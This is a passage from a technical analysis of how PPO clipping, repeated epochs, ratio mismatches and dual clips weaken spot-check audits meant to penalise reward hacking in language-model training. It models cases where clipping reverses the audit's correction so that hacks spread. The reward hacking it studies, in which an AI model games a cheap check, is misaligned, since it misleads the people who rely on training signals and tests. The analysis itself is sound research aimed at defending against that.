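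With several epochs, the sample's own earlier steps also move its ratio toward the clip limit, and its effective weight falls as in the table. Wang noted that clipping and repeated epochs bias PPO even with exact rewards. The spot-check reward can make this existing bias much larger. If an expert checked every output, all advantages would be of ordinary size. At c = 0.002, a sample with an advantage of 1 would need 92 visits to saturate, so it would keep its full weight over four epochs. The audited sample with an advantage of 100 loses three quarters of its relative weight over the same four epochs. A smaller multiplier is much safer. At p = 0.1, the rate at which Wang's PPO method verifies episodes, a sample with an advantage of 10 would need ten visits to saturate and would keep its full weight for ten epochs.

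Reusing samples also has a drawback that doesn't depend on the size of the reward. Sun and colleagues point out that PPO's theory guarantees improvement only through a lower bound, which weakens as the policy moves away from the one that collected the samples. Each further epoch therefore has a weaker guarantee than the one before.

In the limit of many epochs, every isolated sample reaches the sign-based target that Ao and colleagues derived for PPO, and the size of its advantage affects only the overshoot. The size still matters when samples conflict, but the isolated model leaves out these conflicts.

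Gao and colleagues tested how clipping and extra epochs affect the final policy. They used a small simulated policy that chooses among four answers, with a clip range of 0.2, and compared its final probabilities with those their theory predicts for the plain gradient. In one version, each step used the exact average over all possible groups of responses. Clipping affected 54% to 100% of samples early in training, yet every run converged to the predicted policy. This agrees with their proof that, if the steps are small enough, the expected clipped update leaves a policy unchanged exactly when the expected plain update does.

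A second version drew 256 responses at a time and took one, four or eight optimiser steps on each batch. The distance from the predicted policy, summed over the four probabilities, was at most 0.008 with one step, 0.025 with four and 0.074 with eight. Gao and colleagues attribute the increase to later epochs fitting noise in a finite batch.

These results are reassuring only for rewards like those tested, which had no rare, heavily weighted samples. A step that averages over every possible outcome includes the audited and unaudited versions of each output in the right proportions, so their pushes can cancel at the start. A batch of 256 outputs at p = 0.01 contains only two or three audited samples on average, and often none with a particular fault, so later epochs would have much more noise to fit.

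### When ratios do not start at 1

The calculation so far assumes that r is 1 when the update begins. This requires that the outputs come from the policy PPO is about to update and that the same software computes both probabilities in the ratio, but neither condition always holds.

Data can be stale because generation and training often run on separate machines, and the generating machines may still be using parameters from an earlier update. If PPO divides by the probability at generation, the ratio already reflects the updates made since then, so it may start closer to the clipping boundary or farther from it. In the example with c = 0.0002, the audited good program needs ten visits to saturate from a ratio of 1, five from 1.1 and fifteen from 0.9. If earlier updates have already taken the ratio to 1.25, the sample is saturated from the start, and the expert's verdict has no direct effect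 on that update.

A mismatch between the generation and training software has a similar effect, even when the parameters are identical. Fast text-generation programs often use less precise arithmetic than training programs, and they add numbers in a different order. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, measured how much this changes the probabilities of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They gave it 500 questions, sampled the first token of each answer under one numerical format, and recomputed its probability in 32-bit precision.

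| Format used for sampling | Tokens with r off by more than 0.05 | Off by more than 0.10 | Off by more than 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16-bit, finer rounding) | 0.01% or less | 0% | 0% |
| BF16 (16-bit, coarser rounding) | 11.5% to 12.8% | 2.9% to 3.9% | 0.2% to 0.3% |
| 8-bit weights | 34.7% | 22.4% | 10.7% |

Wu and Xu conclude that with 8-bit weights and a clip range of 0.2, PPO would clip about one token in ten at its first step. This is probably twice the true figure, because PPO removes a token's gradient only when its ratio has left the range in the direction its advantage favours. If the sign of the advantage is unrelated to the rounding error, about half of those tokens keep their gradient. With 16-bit formats, hardly any token starts outside the range, though a BF16 token whose ratio starts at 1.1 has less than half the usual distance left before the upper limit. These measurements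 cover one token per answer to short questions, so they do not show how errors develop over a long response.

According to Zheng and colleagues, the training software usually recomputes the old policy's probabilities. If the parameters have not changed, every ratio then starts at exactly 1, and an audited sample's ratio can move the full distance to the clipping limit. But the outputs still come from a slightly different distribution, and the gradient no longer corrects for the mismatch. Wu and Xu measured the resulting bias in the gradient with respect to the logits, using an artificial advantage between −1 and 1. The bias was about 0.4% of the gradient's size for FP16, 3.1% to 3.4% for BF16 with standard attention code, and 11.4% for 8-bit weights.

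At the first step, the audit multiplier does not enlarge this particular bias, because the uncorrected gradient is linear in the advantage and averaging over the audit draw therefore gives the same bias as a full audit. This no longer applies once ratios are far enough from 1 for the clip to act, because clipping is not linear in the advantage.

### Epochs and clipping in practice

In the original PPO experiments, Schulman and colleagues reused each batch for three to fifteen epochs, depending on the task. For their main simulated robotics tasks, they ran ten epochs over batches of 2,048 time steps with minibatches of 64, which gives 320 gradient steps per batch. For a simulated humanoid learning to run, they ran fifteen epochs over batches of 16,384 time steps, or 60 gradient steps. For Atari games, they ran three epochs, or twelve gradient steps, and used a clip range that shrank from 0.1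 to zero over the run.

Recent training recipes for language models mostly make one epoch over each batch. *EPIC* (2026), a study of clipping for language models, generates 512 responses per batch and splits them into eight minibatches, so PPO takes eight steps and uses each response once. *Mind the Domain Gap* (2026), a study of how post-trained models handle new kinds of input, also makes one epoch over each batch of 128 prompts, which means two steps per batch if its update size of 64 also counts prompts. Zheng and colleagues split each batch into four minibatches and describe such splitting as standard practice. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) likewise gives four as an example of the small number of updates in many practical settings.

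The isolated model gives a rough estimate of how much the number of epochs matters. The last column of the table below applies the model to each recipe with p = 0.01 and c = 0.002. Real step sizes differ between recipes, so the column is only a comparison of epoch counts and does not predict the weight in any actual run.

| Recipe | Epochs per batch | Gradient steps per batch | Effective weight in the isolated model |
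|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots (2017) | 10 | 320 | 10 |
| Simulated humanoid (2017) | 15 | 60 | 6.7 |
| Atari games (2017) | 3 | 12 | 33 |
| *EPIC* | 1 | 8 | 100 |
| *Mind the Domain Gap* | 1 | 2 | 100 |
| Gao and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 100 |

A trainer who adds spot checks to a one-epoch recipe therefore avoids the largest loss of weight in the model, which comes from a sample's own earlier steps. Other samples and ratios that do not start at 1 still have an effect. The recipes in *EPIC* and *Mind the Domain Gap* also cap the gradient norm at 1. If a single audited sample dominates its minibatch, this cap shortens the step for the whole minibatch, so every sample in it, including the audited one, has less effect than the model predicts.

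Saturation after one update occurs in ordinary training. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which proposes a clip that keeps some gradient beyond the boundary, reports that tokens with elevated ratios typically lose their gradient after the first on-policy update. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the tokens that clipping affected most often at step 50 of a GRPO run on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. In responses with positive advantages, where the upper limit was 1.28, these tokens included digits, mathematical symbols, common words such as "the", and words that can start or redirect a line of reasoning, such as "Wait", "Since" and "Instead". If an expert gives a response a large bonus for changing its line of reasoning at the right moment, the token that begins the change may be among the first to saturate.

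Published figures for the overall share of clipped tokens are usually low. GRPO clipped at most about 1% of tokens in Zheng and colleagues' runs, as calculated in the previous section. In Gao and colleagues' simulation with sampled batches, the share of clipped samples reached 2.9% with eight steps per batch. *DCPO* (2025) reports that the share of clipped tokens rises during training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper limit, while the trend with GRPO itself depends on model size. *DCPO*'s own method, which widens the range for improbable tokens, clips about a tenth as many tokens as either. The effect of a given clipping range also depends on how the ratio is defined. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, describes a typical range of about 20% for each token's ratio. Applied to GSPO's length-normalised ratio for the whole response,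 a range of 0.2 would be at least 500 times as wide as the limits Zheng and colleagues used, so an audited response could keep its full weight for many more epochs.

The clip can remove most of an audited sample's gradient even when it affects only a small share of all visits. Suppose p = 0.01, PPO runs four epochs, and every audited sample saturates on its first visit while no other sample ever does. The clip then removes the gradient on three of each audited sample's four visits, which reduces its effective weight from 100 to 25. These clipped visits are only 0.75% of all visits, so the usual measure shows almost no clipping.

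For bonuses, the share of clipped tokens is an even weaker guide, because many tokens are already too probable to reach the upper boundary. At a clip range of 0.2, no token with a probability above 0.833 can reach it. In *DCPO*'s run with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, about 95% of generated tokens had a probability above 0.9 after some 60 steps, and about 97% after 100. If an audited response follows the same pattern, at most about one token in twenty can ever reach the upper boundary. Those are also the tokens where the model had a real alternative, and where a bonus could have changed its choice the most.

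## When does clipping only slow the correction, and when does it reverse it?

With enough epochs, every sample reaches its clipping boundary and stops there. With ε = 0.2, a sample's log-probability ends 0.182 higher (log 1.2) if its advantage is positive and 0.223 lower (log 0.8) if its advantage is negative. An audit can therefore change a sample's final log-probability by at most 0.405, the gap between these two values, however large the audit multiplier is.

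The average change in the probability of bad outputs, relative to the other outputs, shows whether the correction still works. A negative number means that training discourages bad outputs. Except where a source is cited, the calculations in this section come from a simplified model, not published results. They assume that no step overshoots the clipping boundary and, at first, that each sampled output's probability moves independently. All the sampled outputs can become more likely at once because outputs that the policy did not sample lose probability.

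### Spot checks without a cheap reward

Suppose the expert's audits are the only source of reward. The trainer gives each faulty output that the expert catches a reward of −1/p and every other output a reward of 0, and it uses the batch mean as the baseline. If the batch contains a catch, the mean is below zero, so every uncaught output has a positive advantage and its log-probability rises by 0.182, whether it is good or faulty. The caught output's log-probability falls by 0.223. If the batch contains no catch, all advantages are zero and the log-probabilities don't change.

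A faulty output therefore moves exactly as a good one does unless the expert catches it, in which case it ends 0.405 lower. The expected difference is −0.405p, compared with −0.405 if the expert checks everything, so clipping shrinks the correction to a fraction p of its full size but does not reverse it.

The correction can become much slower. Under a full audit, the odds of a faulty output relative to a good one fall by a third per batch and halve in about two batches. At p = 0.01, they fall by 0.4% per batch and take about 170 batches to halve.

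*PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* describes a similar slowdown in ordinary training. In its analysis, the clip range affects how many updates take effect, not their size, so it changes the speed of convergence only by a constant factor. But the analysis assumes true advantages, and a proxy reward that favours bad outputs gives most advantages the wrong sign.

### A cheap reward that favours the hack

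This example again uses Li and colleagues' Countdown-Code group of four hacks and four failures. Without an expert check, a hack receives a reward of 1.2 and a failure receives 0.2. A caught hack, whose target reward is −0.8, receives −5.94 at p = 0.28. The example assumes that the expert's checks are independent, that advantages are rewards minus the group mean, and that each response has its own ratio.

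If the expert catches none of the hacks, which happens with probability (1 − p)⁴, the group mean is 0.7. The hacks have an advantage of +0.5 and the failures −0.5, so the hacks end 0.405 above the failures.

Each catch lowers the group mean by 1/(4p), or 0.89 at p = 0.28. A single catch takes the mean to −0.19, which is below the failures' reward of 0.2. The failures and the uncaught hacks then all rise by 0.182, and only the caught hacks fall. If the expert catches k of the four, the hacks end, on average, 0.405 · k/4 below the failures. The expected value of k/4 is p, so the expected log-ratio change of hacks minus failures is

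0.405 · [(1 − p)⁴ − p].

This holds for a full audit and for any p below 0.5, where one catch is always enough to bring the mean below the failures' reward.

| Audit probability p | Chance of no catch | Hacks minus failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.96 | +0.385 |
| 0.05 | 0.81 | +0.310 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | +0.225 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | +0.085 |
| 0.28 | 0.27 | −0.005 |
| 0.4 | 0.13 | −0.110 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.405 |

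Below about p = 0.276, training with clipping encourages hacks, even though the reward is correct on average. Without clipping, the expected advantage would be −0.5 for a hack and +0.5 for a failure at every p. Li and colleagues calculate the same push against hacking, −0.25, for inverse-probability weighting and for a full audit when advantages are mean-centred. The unclipped update discourages hacks because one very large penalty outweighs several small rewards. With clipping, in the many-epoch limit, a penalty and a reward each move the ratio only as far as its clipping boundary, so whichever is more frequent determines the direction of the update.

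The break-even audit probability also depends on the number of hacks in the group. If the other responses are all failures, it is 0.5 with one hack, 0.38 with two, 0.32 with three and 0.20 with seven. A group with few hacks needs more auditing because it is more likely that none are caught. In the model, training at p = 0.28 therefore discourages hacking in groups with four or more hacks and encourages it in groups with fewer, so hacking would become more common again after training had nearly removed it.

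Auditing in blocks makes the problem worse. In this scheme, the expert checks either all the hacks in a group, with probability p, or none of them. Li and colleagues prove that, with mean-centred advantages, this gives the same expected gradient as independent checks. Clipping removes this equivalence, and the expected change becomes 0.405 · (1 − 2p), which is +0.18 at p = 0.28 and stays positive until p reaches 0.5.

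Dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation makes no difference in this limit because it doesn't change any signs, but it caps the penalty before any clipping. For the four-hack group with one catch, Li and colleagues report a normalised advantage of −2.42 for the caught hack, only about four times the size of the +0.59 for each uncaught one. They prove that as p falls towards zero, the expected push returns to what it would be without any audits.

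A median baseline would be worse than a mean. Ao and colleagues use the group's median reward to set the target ratios in the language-model version of their modified loss. With one catch among the four hacks, the median is still 0.2, the failures' own reward, so the failures stay where they are while the three uncaught hacks rise. Averaged over the number of catches at p = 0.28, the expected change is about +0.13 instead of −0.005. Ao and colleagues found that replacing the median with the mean made little difference for a simulated walking robot, and suggest that the two were close in practice, which they are not when penalties are rare and large.

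### Clipping before averaging

Clipping updates before averaging them generally gives a different result from averaging them first. In an example from *One Act, Many Masks* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two responses have advantages of +1 and −1 and the same ratio, which has risen above the upper boundary of 1 + ε. Averaging the advantages first makes the objective zero. Clipping first caps the ratio at 1 + ε for the response with the positive advantage but leaves it unclipped for the other. For a ratio of 1.3 and ε = 0.2, the objective is then (1.2 − 1.3)/2 = −0.05, and its gradient pulls the ratio back down.

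Ma and colleagues reached this example while studying agents whose differently worded responses lead to the same action. Their method gives such responses one shared ratio but keeps their advantages separate. They compared it with averaging the advantages, which would be equivalent if the responses had equal length and there were no clipping. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, sharing the ratio raised the success rate from 71.1% to 77.3% with one way of estimating advantages, but only from 70.2% to 70.3% with another. Unequal response lengths also affect the comparison, so it does not isolate the effect of clipping.

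In a spot check, the corresponding averages are taken over the audit draw. Clipping acts on each draw separately, before the large penalty and the small rewards can average out.

The same failure was already known for optimisers that use only the sign of a gradient. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a gradient that is +4 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise. The mean gradient is +0.25, so an optimiser minimising the function should decrease the parameter. But the sign is negative three times out of four, so equal-sized steps based on the sign increase the parameter on average. The function falls by an average of 1/16 of the step size per step with ordinary gradient steps, but rises by 1/8 with sign-based steps. The paper attributes this to the loss of the gradient's magnitude.

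### When all hacks share one ratio

So far, each output's ratio has moved independently. At the opposite extreme, all outputs that show a behaviour share a single ratio. Suppose a batch contains m faulty programs that share a ratio, each with an advantage of +0.5 when unaudited and −99.5 when caught, as in the earlier example with p = 0.01.

If the batch has no catch, all of these programs push the shared ratio up until it stops at 1.2. If there is a catch, its advantage outweighs up to 198 uncaught programs, so the ratio falls to 0.8. At that point the caught program loses its gradient, and the uncaught ones would push the ratio back up if it fell further. Each batch therefore moves the whole behaviour by one clip width, in the right direction if it has a catch and in the wrong direction if it doesn't.

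The chance of no catch is (1 − p)^m. The average change in log-probability is upwards when

0.182 · (1 − p)^m > 0.223 · [1 − (1 − p)^m],

which means when (1 − p)^m exceeds about 0.55.

| Audit probability p | Outputs with the behaviour needed per batch |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 60 |
| 0.001 | 597 |

As a rule of thumb, the expert has to check an average of about 0.6 outputs with the behaviour per batch. When a batch has several hundred such outputs, one catch no longer outweighs all the others, but the expert will usually catch several.

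Because of this threshold, the behaviour would tend to settle at a certain frequency. While it is rare, most batches have no catch, so it spreads until catches become common enough to push it back. With batches of 512 outputs and p = 0.01, it would fluctuate around 60 outputs per batch, or about 12%, although the true reward favours removing it entirely. At p = 0.001 the threshold is larger than the batch, so nothing in the model stops the behaviour from taking over.

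Without a proxy reward, a shared ratio only strengthens the correction. Catching one output with the behaviour lowers the probability of every output with it, so the expected difference from good outputs is −0.405 times the chance of at least one catch. When m is above 1, this is larger in magnitude than −0.405p.

Gupta (2026), in *Marginally Correct Tool Caches Can Reverse Group-Normalized Policy Updates*, proves a related reversal in which normalisation, rather than clipping, removes the size of reward differences. In the model, a safe action always earns 0.9, while a risky action earns 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. All responses in a group that choose the risky action receive the same random outcome, as can happen when software reuses a tool's stored result. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then leaves only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. Because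 the risky action earns more 80% of the time, training favours it even though its average reward is only 0.8.

For a group of 64 that starts with equal chances of either action, Gupta calculates an expected update of +0.298 towards the risky action, while the true gradient is −0.025. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation keeps the update in the right direction. A larger group doesn't remove the reversal, because it still contains only one random outcome. In a spot check, each output has its own random draw, so a larger batch helps.

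### Where language models lie

Whether samples have separate or shared ratios can make a large difference. If the four hacks in the Countdown-Code group shared one ratio and the failures moved separately, the expected change at p = 0.28 would be −0.19 instead of −0.005. At p = 0.1 it would be +0.13 instead of +0.225, so training would still encourage hacking.

Some evidence suggests that the probabilities of different hacks rise and fall together. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that exploiting a loophole produces a distinct pattern of gradients. Its method compresses each response's gradient into a short vector, clusters the vectors, and labels each cluster after inspecting a few of its members. If hacks do cluster this way, a gradient step against one should also lower the probability of the others.

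Clipping statistics also suggest that training on one response affects others. *DCPO* reports that GSPO, which clips whole responses, discards more than 10% of the responses with non-zero advantages. If a run uses each response only once, the ratios of those responses must have left the clipping range because of updates on other responses or a software mismatch. But this does not show that responses with the same fault move together more than others do.

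Other evidence suggests that the coupling is incomplete. Ma and colleagues took one controlled training step and found that, among responses with the same action, changes in log-probability varied more under the ordinary objective than under their shared ratio. They also split the ordinary update into a part common to all responses with the same action and a part that depends on which response received which advantage. In the six sets of responses they examined, the second part was about as large as the whole update.

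Li and colleagues found something similar for hacks. When they audited only part of a group, choosing which of several similar hacks to penalize added a lot of noise to a single update. If those hacks had shared one ratio, that choice would hardly have mattered. Language models therefore seem to lie between the two extremes, though none of these studies measured how far a penalty on one hack moves the ratios of the others.

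Moya and colleagues point out that coupling can also make a correction against audited hacks lower the probability of correct responses, because both depend on the same parameters. In their experiment with a small neural policy, an unmodified audit correction at first lowered the probability of both. They therefore remove the part of the correction that would change the overall rate at which the cheap check accepts responses. Their theorem still requires the remaining correction to be stronger than the cheap reward's pressure towards hacks. A larger multiplier can supply that strength in plain gradient training, but not in PPO once an audited sample has saturated.

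### Do real runs make enough steps?

One objection is that samples with small advantages never reach their clipping boundaries in practice. In the isolated-sample model, with a step size of c = 0.002, an uncaught hack with an advantage of 0.5 needs 183 visits to reach its boundary, but most recent language-model training recipes use each sample only once.

But a reversal can begin before the small advantages saturate, once the caught hacks have stopped moving while the uncaught ones continue. The table below applies the separate-ratio model to the four-hack group, assuming many small steps. The first column shows how far a sample with an advantage of 1 would move over the whole batch if nothing stopped it. The other columns show the expected change of hacks minus that of failures.

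| Distance for an advantage of 1 | Full audit | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| 0.01 | −0.010 | −0.010 | +0.006 |
| 0.05 | −0.050 | +0.009 | +0.044 |
| 0.1 | −0.100 | +0.025 | +0.092 |
| Many-epoch limit | −0.405 | +0.225 | +0.385 |

At p = 0.1, the direction reverses at a distance of about 0.036, when an uncaught hack with an advantage of 0.5 has moved only a tenth of the way to its boundary. At p = 0.01, it reverses at about 0.003, before such a hack has moved 1% of the way.

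The objection still holds for runs that visit each sample once or twice. At c = 0.002 and p = 0.01, the first visit moves a caught hack well past its clipping boundary, and this overshoot preserves some of its weight. The expected change is in the right direction after one or two visits but reverses from the third. At p = 0.1, the reversal takes about twenty visits. Li and colleagues made two optimiser updates per batch in Countdown-Code and one in LeetCode, their other test environment, so the clip had little or no chance to reverse the correction in those runs. Ten epochs, as in the original robotics experiments, would be enough to reverse it at p = 0.01 but not at p = 0.1.

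These numbers depend on the type of ratio, because ordinary responses saturate much sooner under GSPO's narrow limits. *What Broke & Why* reports that when the clipped ratio is the plain product of a response's token ratios, about 100% of responses fall outside the range and the gradient vanishes.

A cap on the gradient's norm can cause a similar reversal even with one step per batch. Suppose the gradient norm is 0.5 for an ordinary minibatch and 20 for one with a catch, and the trainer caps the norm at 1. The catch then produces a step only twice as long as an ordinary one, instead of forty times as long. If one minibatch in ten has a catch and the other nine push towards the hack, those nine steps add up to 4.5 in the wrong direction, against 1 in the right direction. Adam's rescaling can also lose part of the gradient's magnitude. Karimireddy and colleagues note that Adam is closely related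 to sign-based methods with momentum, and that known examples in which Adam fails to converge rely on the same kind of rare, large gradient.

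## Are rare large penalties and rare large bonuses clipped alike?

PPO uses the same clip range for penalties and bonuses, but a penalty can lower a sample's log-probability further than a bonus can raise it. With ε = 0.2, a bonus can raise it by 0.182 before clipping takes effect, while a penalty can lower it by 0.223, about 22% more. If an output reaches the upper limit in one batch and the lower limit in the next, its probability ends at 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of its starting value. Ten such pairs would lower the probability by about a third. A bonus and a penalty would cancel only if the lower limit were 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

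### Common faults and rare successes

Because the clip limits relative change, the starting probability makes a much larger difference:

| Old probability | Where a penalty saturates | Where a bonus saturates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | never |

In a spot check, penalties tend to act on likely outputs and bonuses on unlikely ones, because training on the proxy reward makes the faults it scores highly more common and the good outputs it scores poorly rarer. In this table, the penalty on a token with probability 0.9 removes 0.18 of probability, 90 times the 0.002 that the bonus adds to a token at 0.01. If an audit caught the same token in every batch, ten penalties would take it from 0.9 to below 0.1, but it would take 22 bonuses to raise it from 0.01 to above 0.5.

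*UP* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that raising the ratio's upper limit to 1.28 changes little here, because a token that starts with a probability of 0.01 can still gain only 0.0028.

A token whose probability starts above 0.833 never saturates upwards, but it has little room to rise. A token at 0.9 can gain at most 0.1, and its gradient shrinks as its probability approaches 1. Such tokens are common. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the probability of the most likely token at each position for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on school mathematics problems. This probability was at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. When the model samples the most likely token at one of these positions, a bonus can hardly raise its probability, but a penalty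 can lower it by at least 0.18 before it saturates.

A penalty lowers a token's probability without indicating which alternatives should gain it. In *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) show that the gradient of A · log π(a) for a sampled token a, taken with respect to the logit of any other token x, is −π(x) · A. When A is negative, this raises the logits of all the alternatives, and raises the most likely ones most, whether they are good or bad. Cutting a token from 0.9 to 0.72 raises the combined probability of the alternatives from 0.10 to 0.28, so a penalty on one fault can nearly triple the probability of another. Chen and colleagues give this as a reason to use a narrower lower clipping range for likely tokens. A bonus directly raises the output to be preferred, and lifting that token from 0.01 to 0.012 takes only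 0.002 from all the others combined.

### When other samples have already moved the ratio

Suppose updates on other samples have raised an audited output's ratio to 1.3 before PPO reaches it. A bonus of +100 then has no gradient, because the ratio is above the clipping limit of 1.2. A penalty of −100 still has a gradient, with a weight of 130 (the ratio of 1.3 times the advantage's size of 100).

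This happens because PPO's objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped values. For the bonus, the values are 120 clipped and 130 unclipped, so the minimum is the clipped value, which is a constant. For the penalty, they are −120 clipped and −130 unclipped, so the minimum is the unclipped value, which still varies with the ratio.

At a ratio of 0.7, by contrast, the penalty has no gradient and the bonus has a weight of 70. But the ratio cannot fall below zero, while it can rise far above 1. The weight of a +100 bonus therefore never exceeds 120, while the weight of a −100 penalty has no fixed ceiling.

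Spot checks tend to produce a mild version of this case. Unaudited copies of a faulty program raise its ratio towards 1.2, so an audited copy in a later minibatch starts with a weight near 120. Unaudited copies of a good program that the cheap tests reject lower its ratio towards 0.8, so an audited copy starts with a weight near 80. The penalty and the bonus must each move the log-probability by 0.405 before they are clipped, but the penalty starts with 1.5 times the bonus's weight.

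Much higher ratios occur in ordinary training, though rarely. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* reports an average ratio of 1.0002 in a GRPO run on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Only 0.215% of tokens had ratios above 1.2, but the largest ratio was about 40.5. A penalty of −100 at that ratio would have a weight of 4,050. Of the tokens outside the clip range with a non-zero advantage, 47% were penalised tokens with raised ratios. Responses of 1,024 tokens or more made up 64% of the samples but contained 84% of these penalised tokens.

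A common safeguard is the dual clip, an added bound on the loss of negative-advantage samples whose ratio has risen far above 1. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it at Tencent for an agent that plays one-against-one matches of the video game Honor of Kings and can beat top professional players. For a negative advantage, the objective becomes

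max( min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ), c · A ),

where c is a constant greater than 1. The dual clip remains in use. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AsyncWebRL*, apply it in all their GRPO runs for web-browsing agents, where the policy that generated a token may be several updates old. They want to prevent a single token that the old policy considered improbable from making an arbitrarily large contribution to the loss.

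Once a penalized token's ratio passes c, the dual clip removes its gradient instead of just capping its weight, because the objective becomes the constant c · A. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* gives the example of a token with a ratio of 5 and an advantage of −1. PPO's objective for this token is −5, with a gradient weight of 5. A dual clip with c = 3 limits the objective to −3 and reduces the gradient weight to zero.

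For audited samples, this means a large penalty can abruptly lose all its weight. The cut-off is at the same ratio whatever the advantage, so with c = 3 a penalty of −100 has a weight of 299 at a ratio of 2.99 and no weight at 3.01. The penalty therefore has no effect on a faulty output whose probability has more than tripled since generation, even though the policy has moved further towards this fault than towards others.

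The same 2026 work proposes bounding all four combinations of advantage sign and ratio direction. It drops the minimum and clips the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2 before multiplying by the advantage, so a sample contributes no gradient when its ratio is outside that range. The table compares the resulting gradient weights for an advantage of size 100.

| Ratio | Penalty, PPO | Penalty, dual clip (c = 3) | Penalty, all-quadrant clip | Bonus, PPO or dual clip | Bonus, all-quadrant clip |
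|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.3 | 130 | 130 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The all-quadrant clip treats penalties and bonuses more alike by discarding corrections of both kinds. If uncaught copies of a faulty program push its ratio just past 1.2, a caught copy in a later minibatch has no effect.

The same rule had failed in Wang and colleagues' robotics tests, but it did well on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, perhaps because so few of the model's token ratios left the range. The model trained on mathematics problems with four optimiser updates per batch, then made 64 attempts at each problem from three competition sets:

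| Clipping rule | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.5% | 59.4% |
| Dual clip (c = 3) | 34.5% | 61.7% |
| Extra bound for bonuses only | 32.6% | 61.9% |
| Extra bound for penalties only | 37.7% | 67.2% |
| All-quadrant clip | 38.3% | 70.3% |

Most of the improvement came from capping penalties. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* concludes that having a finite cap matters more than the cap's value, but the results suggest that the value matters too. The dual clip at 3 left average accuracy unchanged, and loosening the all-quadrant cap from 1.2 to 1.3 caused entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, to collapse.

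The rewards in these runs were ordinary correct-or-incorrect scores, scaled within each group of eight responses. The work attributes the collapse in entropy under plain GRPO to rare tokens whose penalties had about 40 times the usual weight. An audited penalty of −100 has an even greater weight while its ratio is still 1, and that weight applies to every token of the response. These runs did not test whether such a penalty would cause the same collapse.

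### How often an audit catches the behaviour again

A successful penalty makes a behaviour rarer, so later audits catch fewer examples of it, while a successful bonus has the opposite effect.

The following calculation, which is derived here and not a published result, shows how much this matters. Suppose a batch has 1,000 outputs, p is 0.01, and all outputs with the behaviour share one ratio. Suppose also that each catch moves the behaviour's frequency by exactly one clip width and that uncaught outputs have no effect. If the behaviour's frequency is f, a batch has on average 1,000 · 0.01 · f = 10f catches.

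When a penalised behaviour has a frequency of 10%, the auditor catches it about once per batch. Each catch multiplies the frequency by 0.8, so the average wait for the next catch grows by a factor of 1.25. Reaching 1% takes 11 catches, and the waits add up to (1.25¹¹ − 1)/0.25, or about 43 batches. For a behaviour that earns a bonus and starts at 1%, the first wait averages ten batches, and each catch divides the next wait by 1.2.

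| Change in frequency | Catches needed | Average number of batches |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, from 10% to 1% | 11 | 43 |
| Penalty, from 1% to 0.1% | 11 | 426 |
| Bonus, from 1% to 10% | 13 | 54 |

Over the same range, the penalty and the bonus take similar numbers of batches, but the penalty is slowest at the end and the bonus at the start. The last four of the 11 penalties take 27 of the 43 batches, while the first four of the 13 bonuses take 31 of the 54. The next catch is about one batch away when the bonus has raised its behaviour to 10%, but about ten batches away when the penalty has reduced its behaviour to 1%. At ten audits per batch, the first tenfold reduction takes about 430 expert verdicts and the second about 4,260.

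These figures count every catch separately. If several catches in one batch together move the frequency by only one clip width, the fall from 10% to 1% takes about 48 batches, and the rise from 1% to 10% takes about 61.

The clip is responsible for only part of this. Without it, and with small steps, a catch moves the behaviour's log-probability by an amount proportional to 1/p. Write that amount as c/p. The average movement per batch is the number of catches times the movement per catch:

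(1,000 · p · f) · (c / p) = 1,000 · c · f.

The behaviour's frequency remains after the audit probability cancels, so even if the expert checked every output, a penalised behaviour would still fade more and more slowly and a rewarded one would still spread faster and faster.

With the clip, the movement per catch no longer depends on the audit probability p, so auditing a tenth as often makes each row of the table take ten times as many batches. The clip is also why the bonus needs 13 catches and the penalty only 11.

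A full audit with the same clip would reduce the behaviour much faster. Each batch moves the behaviour by one clip width if it contains at least one example, and at a frequency of 1% a batch of 1,000 contains about ten. The fall from 10% to 1% would take 11 batches, and the fall from 1% to 0.1% about 12. Progress slows once the expert catches fewer than about one example per batch, which happens at a frequency of 0.1% under a full audit and at 10% with p = 0.01.

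When the cheap reward favours a fault, this difference in speed also changes the outcome. In the previous section's shared-ratio model, such a fault settles at about 60 outputs per batch when p = 0.01, which is 6% of a batch of 1,000.

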